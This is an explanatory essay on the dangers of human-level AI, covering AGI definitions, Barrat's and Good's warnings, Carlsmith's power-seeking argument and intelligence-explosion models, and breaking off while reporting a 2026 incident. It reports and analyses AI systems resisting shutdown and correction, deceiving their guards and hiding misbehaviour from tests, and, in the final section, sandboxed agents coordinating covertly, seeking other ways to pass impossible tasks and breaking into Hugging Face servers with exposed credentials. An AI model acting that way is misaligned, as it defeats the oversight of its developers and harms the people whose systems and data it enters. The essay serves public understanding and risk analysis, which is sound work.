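# The dangers of human-level AI: arms races, misuse and loss of control

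## What is AGI, and what dangers is it said to bring?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans. A chess program does not qualify, however well it plays, because it can do nothing else. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans in almost every field. It remains hypothetical, but people now dispute whether AGI already exists.

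Those who warn about AGI describe three dangers. People could use it to do great harm, or it could act against the will of those who built it. Companies or states racing to build it first could also leave themselves too little time to prevent either danger. A British statistician published an early version of this warning in 1965, and James Barrat, an American documentary maker, brought it to a wide readership in 2013.

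### Why people disagree on whether AGI exists

No single test settles what counts as AGI. In 1997, Mark Gubrud used the term for systems that rival the human brain and could replace a human in almost any industrial or military operation. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) includes this early use in a table of past definitions. Later definitions also compare AI with humans, but in different respects.

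One way to define AGI is by the work it can do. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, once defined it as an automated system that does economically valuable work as well as humans or better (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*).

Another definition, from *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), requires an AI to match the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The paper scores AI systems on ten broad abilities from a standard theory of human intelligence, including reasoning, working memory and mathematics, each worth a tenth of the total. A system that scores 100% is an AGI. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. GPT-5 earned full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for long-term memory storage, the capacity to keep learning from recent experience. The definition deliberately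 excludes specialised professional know-how, so a system could in principle score 100% and still be unable to do a tax lawyer's job.

In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize, a foundation that builds tests for AI, reserves the term AGI for systems that can learn anything a person can, just as efficiently. This definition gives little weight to what a system already knows.

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects to all such measures on the grounds that human cognition is not itself general, so "general" and "human-level" conflict. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) replaces the yes-or-no question with a scale of generality, on which one level requires success across the majority of human cognitive task domains and the next requires success across all of them. Much of the disagreement over AGI is about which of these two levels should be called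 AGI.

The definitions of AGI conflicted when OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era" (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). He presented this as his personal belief and left users to decide for themselves. According to Forlini, he also said that AGI had come in bits and pieces, though he had once expected one big moment. Android Authority noted that OpenAI did not officially claim to have built AGI.

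ARC Prize published its own results the same day. Its test, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small turn-based games that come without instructions. The player has to explore, work out what the goal is and plan a way to reach it. Humans can solve all of them. ARC Prize ran Astra through two different harnesses, a harness being the software that connects a model to a task:

- With the standard harness, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write, Astra scored 62.7%.
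- With a harness that preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories, using features OpenAI designed, Astra scored 99.9%.

The Next Web, in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, took the gap as a reason to distrust the higher figure. ARC Prize treats the two figures as measuring different things. One shows how models compare under equal conditions, and the other shows how well a model does with its maker's own tools. The second result is still impressive by ARC Prize's own definition, half of which is efficiency. With the OpenAI features, Astra needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels.

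Even so, the foundation wrote that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". The games have fixed rules and closed goals, unlike the world outside them. ARC Prize also expects a future AGI to solve the games with the standard harness, where Astra fell well short. This does not refute Brockman, who named no test that Astra had to pass. But his welcome rests on a judgement about where the threshold lies, and others can place it elsewhere based on the same results. GPT-5's score of 57% cannot settle the matter either, since Hendrycks and colleagues published it eleven months before Astra appeared.

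Forecasts of when AGI will arrive vary partly because forecasters define it differently. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and people with a record of accurate prediction, uses a demanding definition, under which AI must beat a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. In its June 2026 report, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert gave 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047, assuming AGI arrives before 2100. In July 2026, users of Metaculus, a public forecasting site, predicted "weakly general AI" in August 2028 and a "first general AI system", which must also have the robotic skill to assemble a model car, in October 2032. The AI Futures Project, a research group, tracks the length of tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person. Its April 2026 *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*,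 by Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, estimates that this length doubles every 4 to 4.5 months.

An AI system can be dangerous before people agree on whether it counts as AGI. One that can break into well-defended computer networks is dangerous even if it cannot remember last week's conversation.

### Frontier models, agents and alignment

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. GPT-4 was one in 2023 but no longer is. As of autumn 2026, Astra is a frontier model. OpenAI trained it on more than 100,000 specialised processors, which helps explain why only a few companies compete at this level.

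An agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser, a terminal or other programs. A chatbot asked about a contract produces text, while an agent can open the file, reformat it and send it on. OpenAI showed a video at the launch in which Astra formatted a legal contract and built a 3D game while searching for food and booking a tennis court. The difference matters a lot for safety because a person can read a chatbot's bad answer and ignore it, but an agent may have acted on its error before anyone looks.

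Alignment is the degree to which an AI system's goals and behaviour match what its developers intend. A system's goals are the outcomes its behaviour works towards, whether or not it has feelings or consciousness. Developers cannot guarantee this match, because they do not write a frontier model's behaviour line by line. They train the model on large amounts of data, reward some outputs over others, and then test the result. Barrat gives the example of a system that is told to eliminate cancer and does so by killing people.

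OpenAI calls Astra its most aligned model. Axios reports that the company also acknowledged a serious decline in how well people can monitor the model, which was harder to monitor in tests of whether it could evade oversight. A model may behave better in tests while its reasoning becomes harder to inspect, but that difficulty weakens the evidence that its behavior has really improved.

### The three dangers, with a case of each

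Misuse is harm that people cause on purpose with an AI system. Barrat, in Next Big Idea Club's *The Intelligence Explosion*, points to the Xinjiang region of western China, where surveillance systems track tens of millions of people. These systems do what their operators want, so better alignment would not protect the people being watched. Frontier models extend the worry to skills that few people have. Astra is the first model OpenAI has rated "critical" for cybersecurity, meaning it can potentially find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI therefore restricts the strongest of these capabilities to a small group of trusted testers.

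Loss of control means that AI systems act against the will of the people responsible for them, and people cannot readily correct or stop them. In July 2026, it was disclosed that OpenAI models had escaped from a sandbox, a closed environment for testing, and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The public had no access to those models, so limits on who may use a product could not have prevented the breach. OpenAI afterwards added monitoring and further isolated its training environments, so the case is a much better example of AI acting against its developers' will than of AI that people cannot readily correct or stop.

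Competition, by contrast, does harm indirectly, by reducing the safety margin, which is the time, testing and protective measures between what a system can do and what its developers can safely manage. OpenAI faced this pressure when it released Astra. It slowed the launch to add safety tests after determining that the model's cyber capabilities might reach the critical level. Anthropic, Meta and Google announced updates to their own leading models the same week Astra came out. Longer testing would have given customers more time to switch to one of those rivals. The episode is evidence that caution carries a commercial risk, but OpenAI did accept a delay, so it does not prove that rivalry cut the testing short.

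### Where the warning came from

Irving John Good was a statistician who had broken German codes with Alan Turing in the Second World War. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined such a machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, leading to what Good called an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention humans need ever make, but only if it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

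Writers who quote the passage often leave out that proviso and the paper's opening sentence, in which Good declared that the survival of man depended on building the machine early. He thought the machine's value to the world would be immense, "although the sign is uncertain", and he described the paper as speculative. He wrongly expected the machine to be built before the end of the twentieth century.

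Good later reversed himself. In 1998 he wrote a short biographical note for an award from a society of computer engineers. *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an extract from Barrat's book, describes how Good's former assistant gave Barrat a copy. In the note, Good suspected that "survival" should read "extinction", because international competition meant that "we cannot prevent the machines from taking over". He had thus linked loss of control to racing between countries fifteen years before Barrat's book came out.

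Barrat came to the subject in 2000, when he interviewed the inventor Ray Kurzweil, the roboticist Rodney Brooks and the novelist Arthur C. Clarke for a documentary about *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Kurzweil and Brooks were optimists, but Clarke thought humans would probably have to compete with superintelligent machines for survival. Clarke's answer prompted Barrat to interview AI researchers, and *Our Final Invention: Artificial Intelligence and the End of the Human Era* (2013) grew out of those conversations. The book collects other people's arguments and contains no experiments of Barrat's own.

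On loss of control, Barrat followed the AI researcher Steve Omohundro in arguing that a self-improving machine will seek resources and avoid being switched off, whatever its goal, because both help it to reach that goal. The book illustrates this with the story of the "Busy Child", a system that outgrows its makers. On misuse, Barrat told Smithsonian magazine, in *What Happens When Artificial Intelligence Turns On Us?*, that his own contribution was to argue that people would misuse AI well before it reached human-level intelligence. He cited mass data-mining by the US National Security Agency and work on autonomous weapons in 56 countries. On competition, he said that an "intelligence race" was already under way, driven mainly by profit. He named Google, IBM and the Pentagon's research agency among the competitors, at a time when OpenAI, now one of the leaders, did not yet exist.

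Reviewers mostly took the question seriously and doubted parts of the answer. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in a *New Yorker* article that the Oxford Martin School reposted, found a "hole" in the claim that any sufficiently capable goal-driven system will seek resources and protect itself. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, had shown no interest in acquiring anything. Marcus allowed that the goals of machines could change once they reprogrammed themselves, and concluded that Barrat was "right to ask". His counterexample was a fair one in 2013, but it concerned a machine that could only play chess. It carries less weight against agents with access to browsers and networks, whose behaviour people can now observe. (Marcus is also among the co-authors of the 2025 definition of AGI as a well-educated adult's abilities.)

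Seth Baum, who studies global catastrophic risks, gave the book a warmer review in Scientific American's *Our Final Invention: Is AI the Defining Issue for Humanity?*. He disclosed that he knew Barrat, that the book cited his research, and that he was an unpaid adviser to an institute that features heavily in it. He was less convinced than Barrat that AI would cause serious harm, but thought even a small chance of it deserved serious attention. His main criticism was that only about half a chapter dealt with what people could do about the danger.

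Berke, in *The Future of Artificial Intelligence*, an essay for a US Air Force journal, compared Barrat with Kurzweil and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. She faulted all three for neglecting earlier technologies whose feared outcomes never came. Nuclear weapons had also prompted predictions of the end of the world, and in her account deliberate cooperation, safeguards and technical limits averted it. The nuclear case suggests that catastrophe can be avoided, though avoiding it took work.

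A second edition followed in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. In its preface, Barrat stressed that many abilities of the GPT models, such as writing computer programs, had been unplanned, and that other models had shown harmful ones, including lying to get past a test meant to keep machines out. Gray (2023), in *The human era is ending*, called the book "prescient" and agreed that commercial and geopolitical rivalry ruled out a pause. But Gray saw no reason to expect a single dominant machine mind, and thought that conflicts between AI systems might wreck them and leave human survivors. Barrat's new examples strengthen his case that developers cannot fully predict what they build. Because an unplanned skill is not a drive, the examples give weaker support to his older claim about machines that protect themselves and gather resources.

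Barrat's next book, *The Intelligence Explosion: When AI Beats Humans at Everything* (2025), applies the argument to generative AI, which produces text and images. In his summary for the Next Big Idea Club, he adds a danger between misuse and racing: whoever controls a superintelligence could hold unprecedented power over everyone else. He also warns that AI-controlled weapons could escalate a conflict faster than humans can intervene, and compares this with the stock market "flash crash" of May 2010, when trading algorithms bought and sold faster than people could follow. He had become more pessimistic, writing that he did not think humanity would make it. Publishers Weekly judged that the book "frightens more than it convinces" and objected that he gave little room to other views.

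## Why might a human-level system escape human control?

Barrat opens *Our Final Invention* with the story of the Busy Child, an AI system that runs on a supercomputer and rewrites its own program every few minutes, becoming 3% more intelligent each time. Its makers expect an intelligence explosion, so they disconnect the computer from the internet and every other network. The system soon passes human level, and within two days it is a thousand times more intelligent than any person. This timing is consistent with the story's assumptions, since 3% gains compound to a thousandfold increase after about 234 rewrites, which would take 39 hours at ten minutes each.

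The Busy Child now has reasons to escape. Whatever its goal, it cannot achieve it if someone switches it off, and more energy and computing power would help. So it tries to persuade or trick its guards into releasing it. It might promise them longer lives, or protection from the AI that a rival country is building. It might pretend to have lost its abilities, so that someone connects a laptop to look for the fault. Once free, it hides copies of itself on other computers, seizes control of power and water systems, and in the worst case turns the Earth's matter into materials it can use. Barrat stresses that it need not hate people to do this, just as people plough up the dens of field mice without hating them.

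The story illustrates a fear and proves nothing. Barrat even writes that any behaviour people can imagine for such a system is potentially as true as any other, which sits awkwardly with his confidence about what it would do. But without the supercomputer and the two-day timetable, there is still an argument that people can check one step at a time:

1. Training may give a system goals that nobody intended.
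2. Most goals make survival, resources and freedom from correction useful.
3. A capable system can act on this.
4. People fail to notice, or fail to stop it, in time.

Several writers developed this argument. The second premise comes from Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the source of Barrat's claims about self-protection and resources. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) added that a highly intelligent system could in principle have almost any goal, and described how quickly such a system might outgrow its makers. Ngo and colleagues' *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) applied the argument to deep learning, the method behind today's frontier models. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares take the bleakest view of training in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, arguing that developers grow these systems rather than design them, and so cannot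 choose their goals.

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) gives the fullest version of the argument and the most detail on how people might fail to stop such a system. Carlsmith wrote it at Open Philanthropy, an organisation that funds work on AI risk, and assigned a probability to each step.

### How a system could end up with the wrong goal

Developers select a system for its measured behaviour but, as Carlsmith points out, do not directly control its objectives. This can go wrong in two ways.

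One reason is reward misspecification, in which developers reward the wrong thing. In a talk on his paper, posted as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro imagined a chess robot that keeps a count of its wins and is told to make that count as large as possible. The robot can do this without playing chess, by adding to the count. He compared it to the laboratory rats that pressed a lever to stimulate their own pleasure centres and refused food. His remedy was to define the goal by what should happen in the world, so that only real wins count. This works for chess because people can define a win exactly. Nobody can define honest advice or good research that exactly, so developers have to reward something measurable instead, such as the approval of people who rate the answers.

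The other is goal misgeneralisation, in which developers reward the right thing but the system learns a different goal that happened to earn the same reward in training. The standard example comes from CoinRun, a simple video game in which an agent runs through a level full of hazards and earns a reward only for reaching a coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes agents trained on levels where the coin always lay at the right-hand end. When the coin was placed elsewhere, the agents still dodged the hazards, but they generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level.

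Later experiments show how easily people could miss this fault. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels did not seek out the coin when it was placed at random, and kept moving right after passing it. The coin often lay on the way to the end, so the agent still got it in 59.13% of these levels, which looks like partial success. A baseline agent got it 55.50% of the time, and the researchers thought the trained agent's small lead might come from its skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

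More varied training helps here too. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with the coin placed anywhere in the rightmost fifth of each training level, and those agents went for the coin wherever it was. But the researchers knew which feature to vary because they had created the problem themselves. Developers of a general agent have to guess which of the many regularities in their training data it has learned to follow.

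These experiments support the claim that training can produce unintended goals. But a game character that runs past a coin is harmless, and the experiments don't show whether unintended goals would be dangerous in a more capable system.

### Why survival and resources help with almost any goal

An instrumental goal is one a system pursues because it helps achieve some other goal. Omohundro argued that a few instrumental goals serve nearly every final goal. He called them drives, meaning tendencies that will be "present unless explicitly counteracted".

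Self-protection is the simplest drive that could lead a system to escape human control. A chess robot can't play chess once someone turns it off, so by its own standard almost any action that prevents this is worth taking. Omohundro later condensed this argument in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016). He wrote that his nine-year-old nephew understood it easily, but that members of his audiences had stood up, red in the face, to object.

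A system also has reason to acquire resources, since space, time, energy and matter help with almost any task. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, imagined a system that sets out to prove a famous mathematical conjecture and uses up the Earth to build the computers it needs. A system has reason to improve itself too, because a better algorithm helps with everything it does afterwards. It even has reason to resist correction. If someone changes its goal from winning at chess to winning at draughts, it will win less chess, so the change is bad by the goal it has now.

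Omohundro supported this with a theorem from economics. An agent's utility function assigns each outcome a number according to how desirable it is. Under the theorem, an agent that does not behave as if it maximises the expected value of some utility function can be exploited. He gave the example of a traveller who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis, and so drives in circles for ever, wasting time and fuel. Omohundro expected a self-improving system to find and remove such flaws in itself until it acted like the rational agent of economic theory.

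Omohundro allowed for exceptions, though he regarded them as odd. A system might delete part of its utility function to save memory. Carl Shulman, a researcher on AI risk, pointed out to him that a system in a conflict might adopt a desire for revenge, even though acting on it would harm the system, and let its opponent know as a deterrent. A plainer gap in Omohundro's argument is that an agent's goals cannot be inferred from a theorem about consistency. A chess robot that cares only about its current game has little reason to acquire power stations.

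Carlsmith avoids relying on the theorem. His argument concerns systems with three properties:

- They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion.
- They make and carry out plans on the basis of a model of the world.
- Their model is accurate enough to show what they would gain from power over people.

A system that can plan and has an accurate picture of the world could identify access to money or computers as useful for its task, whether or not its preferences meet a theorem's conditions. Carlsmith thinks developers will have strong reasons to build such systems because these abilities are useful in many jobs. Companies already sell agents that plan over many steps.

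### Would human-level ability be enough?

A clever person cannot take over the world alone, and a single AI system of the same ability probably could not either. But software has advantages that a person lacks, even if it is no more intelligent.

A person takes decades to raise and train, but anyone with enough computers can run many copies of a trained AI model. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) note in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that AI systems could therefore come to far outnumber people. They could also work faster than people. Carlsmith contrasts neurons, which fire at most a few hundred times a second, with processors that run at about two billion cycles a second. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because a model needs an enormous number of calculations to produce one thought. But hardware, unlike the brain, can be improved, and a system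 that worked only ten times faster than a person would do ten weeks' work in one.

Copies of one system may also coordinate well, because they could share what they know more completely than people in an organisation, who lose a lot to misunderstanding, rivalry and meetings. Carlsmith adds that even systems with different goals might work together against people who threaten them all. At first, the systems could manage without robots by paying or persuading people to act for them, and they could earn the money by selling useful services.

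A system that tried to escape human control could still fail. Laboratory experiments take time however fast the system thinks, and factories and roads are designed for human bodies. Each copy of the system would also need processors, which somebody owns and pays to power. Some writers compare humans to chimpanzees, whose fate now depends on a more intelligent species. Carlsmith calls the comparison suggestive but far from airtight. Chimpanzees are more intelligent than mice but have never controlled them. People can also shape the AI systems they build, whereas chimpanzees had no say in how humans evolved.

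The argument that human-level AI is dangerous therefore depends on how many copies are running. One misaligned system with the skills of a good programmer is a security problem that its owner can probably deal with. A million copies that do much of the world's programming would be much harder to control, especially if people had come to depend on them.

### What an intelligence explosion would add

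I. J. Good's intelligence explosion depends on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors, which then do the same. The argument for loss of control does not require an explosion, but an explosion would give people less time to notice and correct a misaligned system, and would make the system harder to resist.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) lists several further dangers. Capabilities might advance faster than safety research, and faster than a company or a society can deliberate. Larger jumps between models would remove the chance to learn from moderately dangerous ones. A single misaligned system could deliberately corrupt all its successors. A lead of a few months over a rival would also mean a much larger gap in ability, which raises the stakes of any race.

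Philosophers and economists disagree about whether such an explosion is likely. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) disputes the assumption that growth would stay fast for long enough to produce one. In a model that Bostrom used, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold after 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months. Thorstad replies that such extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, and that early growth is a poor guide to later growth. A 1960 model of world population projected an infinite number of people by 2026, but demographers now expect the population to level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

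Thorstad also argues that good ideas become harder to find. American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs for every billion dollars of research spending in the 1950s, and less than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. Computer chips kept improving between 1971 and 2014 only because chip makers spent vastly more on researchers and equipment, as the productivity of their research fell eighteen-fold.

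The chip example can also support the other side. Chip makers had to hire those extra researchers, but AI systems that improve themselves would also add to the supply of researchers. Ord sets out how economists model this. Let A be the efficiency of the AI systems that do the research. A simple model of its growth is

dA/dt = kAʳ

where k is a constant and r says how strongly progress feeds on itself. If r is 1, growth is exponential. If r is greater than 1, the curve climbs ever more steeply and reaches infinity at a definite date, which mathematicians call a singularity. With a fixed amount of computing power, doubling the efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers at work, and r becomes 1 + λ − β. The term λ measures how much extra researchers add, allowing for duplicated effort, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If λ is 0.7 and β is 0.5, then r is 1.2 and growth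 explodes even though ideas are getting harder to find. If β is 0.9, r is 0.8 and it does not.

So Thorstad's evidence that ideas get harder to find cannot settle the question without a comparison of the two terms. The economists' model also has a gap because, as Ord notes, it describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour, and having more workers of the same ability is different from having a more intelligent one.

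Ord then raises a different difficulty, which the standard equation obscures. Improvement comes in steps, and each takes some time, which he calls the generation time. An early model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff shows why this matters. Suppose AIs doing research need two years to double the speed of computers. They then run on the faster machines, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that six months. If this pattern continues, infinitely many doublings fit into four years. But if no step can take less than, say, a month, only a finite number fit into any finite period, and the curve never reaches infinity, however large each gain is.

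Ord proves that, in his step-by-step model, a singularity occurs only if the generation times shrink so fast that their sum is finite, while the gains add up without limit. He thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can come arbitrarily close to zero. Designing a successor to today's chip-making machines takes decades, and improving the way a model learns takes months. An AI system can rewrite its own harness in seconds, but Ord expects such quick improvements to run out soon if the model itself stays the same. The Busy Child looks implausible on this account because it improves its program every few minutes and never has to wait for new chips or a long training run.

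He expects a less dramatic course, though not a reassuring one. Progress would first grow at the pace of human research. As AI took over more of the work, each step would take less time and growth would speed up, until the steps could get no shorter. Fast exponential growth would follow, then a plateau at an unknown level. Even a constant tenfold speed-up, without an explosion, would produce a decade of progress each year.

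Ord mentions early examples of AI automating AI research, such as systems that found faster ways to multiply matrices, a basic operation in AI, or that help write the code for new models. In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that the share of its AI research and development work that Claude "leads" rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. People supervised that work. The figure needs an outside check because Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

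Claude's share of the work also differs from the resulting gain in speed. If Claude's 26% took no time and the rest took as long as before, the whole would go about 1.35 times as fast. At 50% it would go twice as fast, and at 90% ten times as fast. This calculation leaves out any help Claude gives with the remaining work, but it shows why the last tasks to be automated matter most. Claude's share has risen steeply since February but is still far from giving Ord's tenfold speed-up.

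Ord warns against reading too much into any such trend. Monthly growth of 10%, then 20%, then 30% could continue in that pattern forever without producing a singularity, even though it would look like the start of one. The popular measure of how long a task AI can complete could also rise to infinity just because a system stopped making mistakes on one kind of computer work, even if it still lacked creativity or the ability to keep learning. Ord suggests that leading companies should report their generation times.

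AI researchers are divided over the argument that a feedback loop, in which AI does nearly all research, could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. In the survey by Grace and colleagues (2024), *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the median respondent gave this argument a 41–60% chance of being broadly correct. That answer has hardly changed since a 2016 survey, so it does not reflect what researchers have learned from agents that now do part of their work.

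### Could people switch it off?

At present, people can usually keep AI systems under control. Frontier models run in data centres whose owners and staff can cut the power. OpenAI was still able to tighten its controls after the Hugging Face breach.

In *Couldn't we just turn AGI off*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre expects AI systems to become harder to shut down. He compares future systems to social media and the internet, which nobody can now turn off. Even if the off switch still worked, a sudden shutdown would badly hurt a hospital or bank that relies on AI every day. A system might also have copied itself. Carlsmith considers a case with so many backups that people would have to shut down the internet or destroy every computer to remove them all.

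Concealment is a greater worry, because people only use an off switch when they think something is wrong. A misaligned system with long-term goals would have reason to behave well while people could easily correct it. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) lists as a precondition that the system knows it is an AI and whether it is in training or in use. Without this knowledge, it cannot save its bad behaviour for when nobody is testing it. Evidence on whether current models have this knowledge matters more to the argument than any thought experiment about chess.

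Carlsmith also takes seriously the possibility that people will manage to contain misaligned systems. Such systems might steal money or seize infrastructure, and people might stop them each time. After a serious accident, governments could pass laws and companies could withdraw products. Accidents led countries such as the United States to cut back on nuclear power, and ethical objections have held back human cloning. But people can learn from failures this way only if the failures are visible, small enough to survive, and far enough apart to allow time to act. They also need safe methods that are cheap enough to use. If a safer system costs more or does less, careful developers will be at a disadvantage unless their competitors adopt the same precautions.

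### Would intelligence bring morality?

Some people expect a very intelligent system to work out what is right and then do it. Waser argued in 2008 that ethics is an "attractor" for intelligent behaviour, so highly capable systems would tend towards it. On this view, Omohundro's chess robot would become less ruthless as it became more capable.

Bostrom replies that intelligence and final goals are independent, at least in principle. Carlsmith illustrates this with suicide chess, a variant in which the player tries to lose. Making a program more intelligent will make it better at losing, but will not make it try to win or to reduce poverty instead. Similarly, a system could understand perfectly well what people mean by "good" without being motivated to act on it.

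This shows that an intelligent system need not be moral, but not how often training will produce an immoral one. Carlsmith grants that high intelligence and good goals might go together in practice. Frontier models learn from human writing, and developers reward them for considerate answers, so there is no reason to think that their goals are picked at random from all possible goals. AI systems can also benefit from cooperating with people. But cooperation is most beneficial between parties of similar strength, and Carlsmith thinks it unwise to rely on this incentive if AI systems become much more powerful than people. He also finds little comfort in human history, in which intelligent people have planned many atrocities.

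### From drives to takeover

Even if a system has reason to gather resources and avoid shutdown, it may have better reasons not to rebel. It could lose everything if it tried and failed, while cooperation might get it most of what it needs. Companies also seek resources, and they usually get them by selling things. If a system's goal is modest, or ends with its current task, a small chance of ruling the world would hardly help. Carlsmith also notes that developers might train out the worst behaviour, such as directly harming people, but leave a milder tendency to seek power.

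These points make a takeover less likely than the Busy Child story suggests. They protect less well against a system whose goals have no natural limit, because its chances of success grow with its abilities. They also have to hold for every powerful system anyone deploys, including those from the least careful developers.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to this whole account in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to change the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations have to reorganise before they can make good use of it. They also doubt that people would hand important decisions to a system that had not yet proved reliable. On their view, a system's power depends on what people let it do, and people can refuse to give it that power. Rendall and colleagues report a similar doubt about rapid change, which is that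 even brilliant ideas have to pass through procurement and production before they have any effect.

Experience with earlier technologies supports this, and it is strong evidence against any scenario in which an AI system controls the world's infrastructure within days. Slow adoption gives less protection inside an AI company, because a developer can use a new model for its own research long before hospitals or banks adopt it. The Hugging Face breach involved models that no customer had adopted.

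### Carlsmith's estimate

Carlsmith turned the argument into six claims about the period up to 2070 and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability that all six claims are true. In the last line, an existential catastrophe is an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity.

| Claim | Probability | Product so far |
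|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build systems with the three properties | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than versions that would seek power but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some systems in use seek power in unintended ways and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
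| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The result is about 5%. Carlsmith gave only 40% to the claim about building safe systems because testing might reveal most problems, and training might remove many tendencies to seek power. He expected warning signs before any failure that cost a trillion dollars, by his estimate about six times the damage of Hurricane Katrina. He also thought damage on that scale was very different from humans losing all power.

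The total is sensitive to each factor. Raising the chance that safe systems prove much harder to build from 40% to 80% doubles the result to 10.3%, while lowering it to 10% reduces the result to 1.3%. Raising the chance that the systems will be possible by 2070 from 65% to 100% gives 7.9%. The survey by Grace and colleagues gives some support for a figure above 65%. Its respondents gave AI a 50% chance of outperforming people at nearly all tasks by 2047, and Carlsmith's definition requires less than that.

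Carlsmith had little confidence in the exact number. With low and high values for all six claims, his result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending partly on his mood. In May 2022, a year after he released the report, he raised the total to more than 10%. The note announcing this gives no new values for the claims, so readers cannot tell which ones he had reconsidered.

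The method may also produce too low an estimate, for three reasons. People hesitate to call anything nearly certain, so the product tends to shrink as an argument gains steps. Six claims at 90% each come to only 53%. People may also fail to fully imagine that the earlier claims have come true, and so set the later probabilities too low. And a catastrophe could happen by a route that the six claims leave out. Carlsmith tried a version with only three claims and again got about 5%, but he admitted that he was by then used to thinking in terms of the original six.

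Other objections point the other way. Carlsmith observed that detailed visions of the future usually turn out wrong, often in ways that nobody had discussed. He added that he had chosen to work on the subject and had talked about it mostly with friends and colleagues who already worried about it. There is also no record of past AI takeovers to check such a forecast against, as insurers check theirs against past accidents.

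The number is therefore weak evidence of how large the danger is, and is more useful for locating disagreements. Two people who put the risk at 0.5% and 5% may disagree only about how hard it is to build a system that does not seek power, and experiments on real systems can help show which of them is closer to right.

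## Have AI systems already acted outside their developers' control?

In 2026, agents running on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google entered computer systems they had no permission to use. Most of the known cases happened during training or tests. The most serious known case was the break-in at Hugging Face in July. It is also the best documented, because OpenAI published a technical report on it and let outside researchers read the agents' records.

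### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. In the test, an agent receives a program with a known weakness and has to exploit it to retrieve a hidden string of data, called a flag. OpenAI ran the test in a sandbox and, to see the models' full ability, switched off the safeguards that normally block dangerous cyber activity.

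Some of the tasks were probably impossible, though nobody intended this. OpenAI later found that none of its models had solved 198 of the 898 tasks. The agents rarely gave up, and some had budgets large enough to run for days. When an agent could not find the intended solution, it often looked for another way to pass.

OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents and meant each to work alone. On 8 July, some began leaving notes for one another in a service that supplied software to their sandboxes. One agent found the notes and wrote in its reasoning, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board".

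Two staff members from METR, which evaluates frontier models, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing what followed. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts about 1,200 agents that had used the message board by 13 July and more than 70,000 messages and files. The agents gave themselves names, divided up the work and set rules for vetoing one another's plans. One coordinator sent hundreds of assignments. It had taken over from an agent with the same task and a smaller budget, which passed on its notes.

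Agents also got onto the internet, where they found login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed. On 11 July, they broke into Hugging Face's production systems. Less than 13 hours after running their first commands on one server, they had administrator-level access across several groups of servers. They ran commands on 41 servers and copied four private code repositories and some private data. About 700 agents took part. METR estimates that 95% of them ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already available to the public in a more restricted form.

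Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all the main coordinators METR had identified in the attack. METR suspects some outside process ended their runs, but does not know what it was. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents the next day.

### What the agents were looking for

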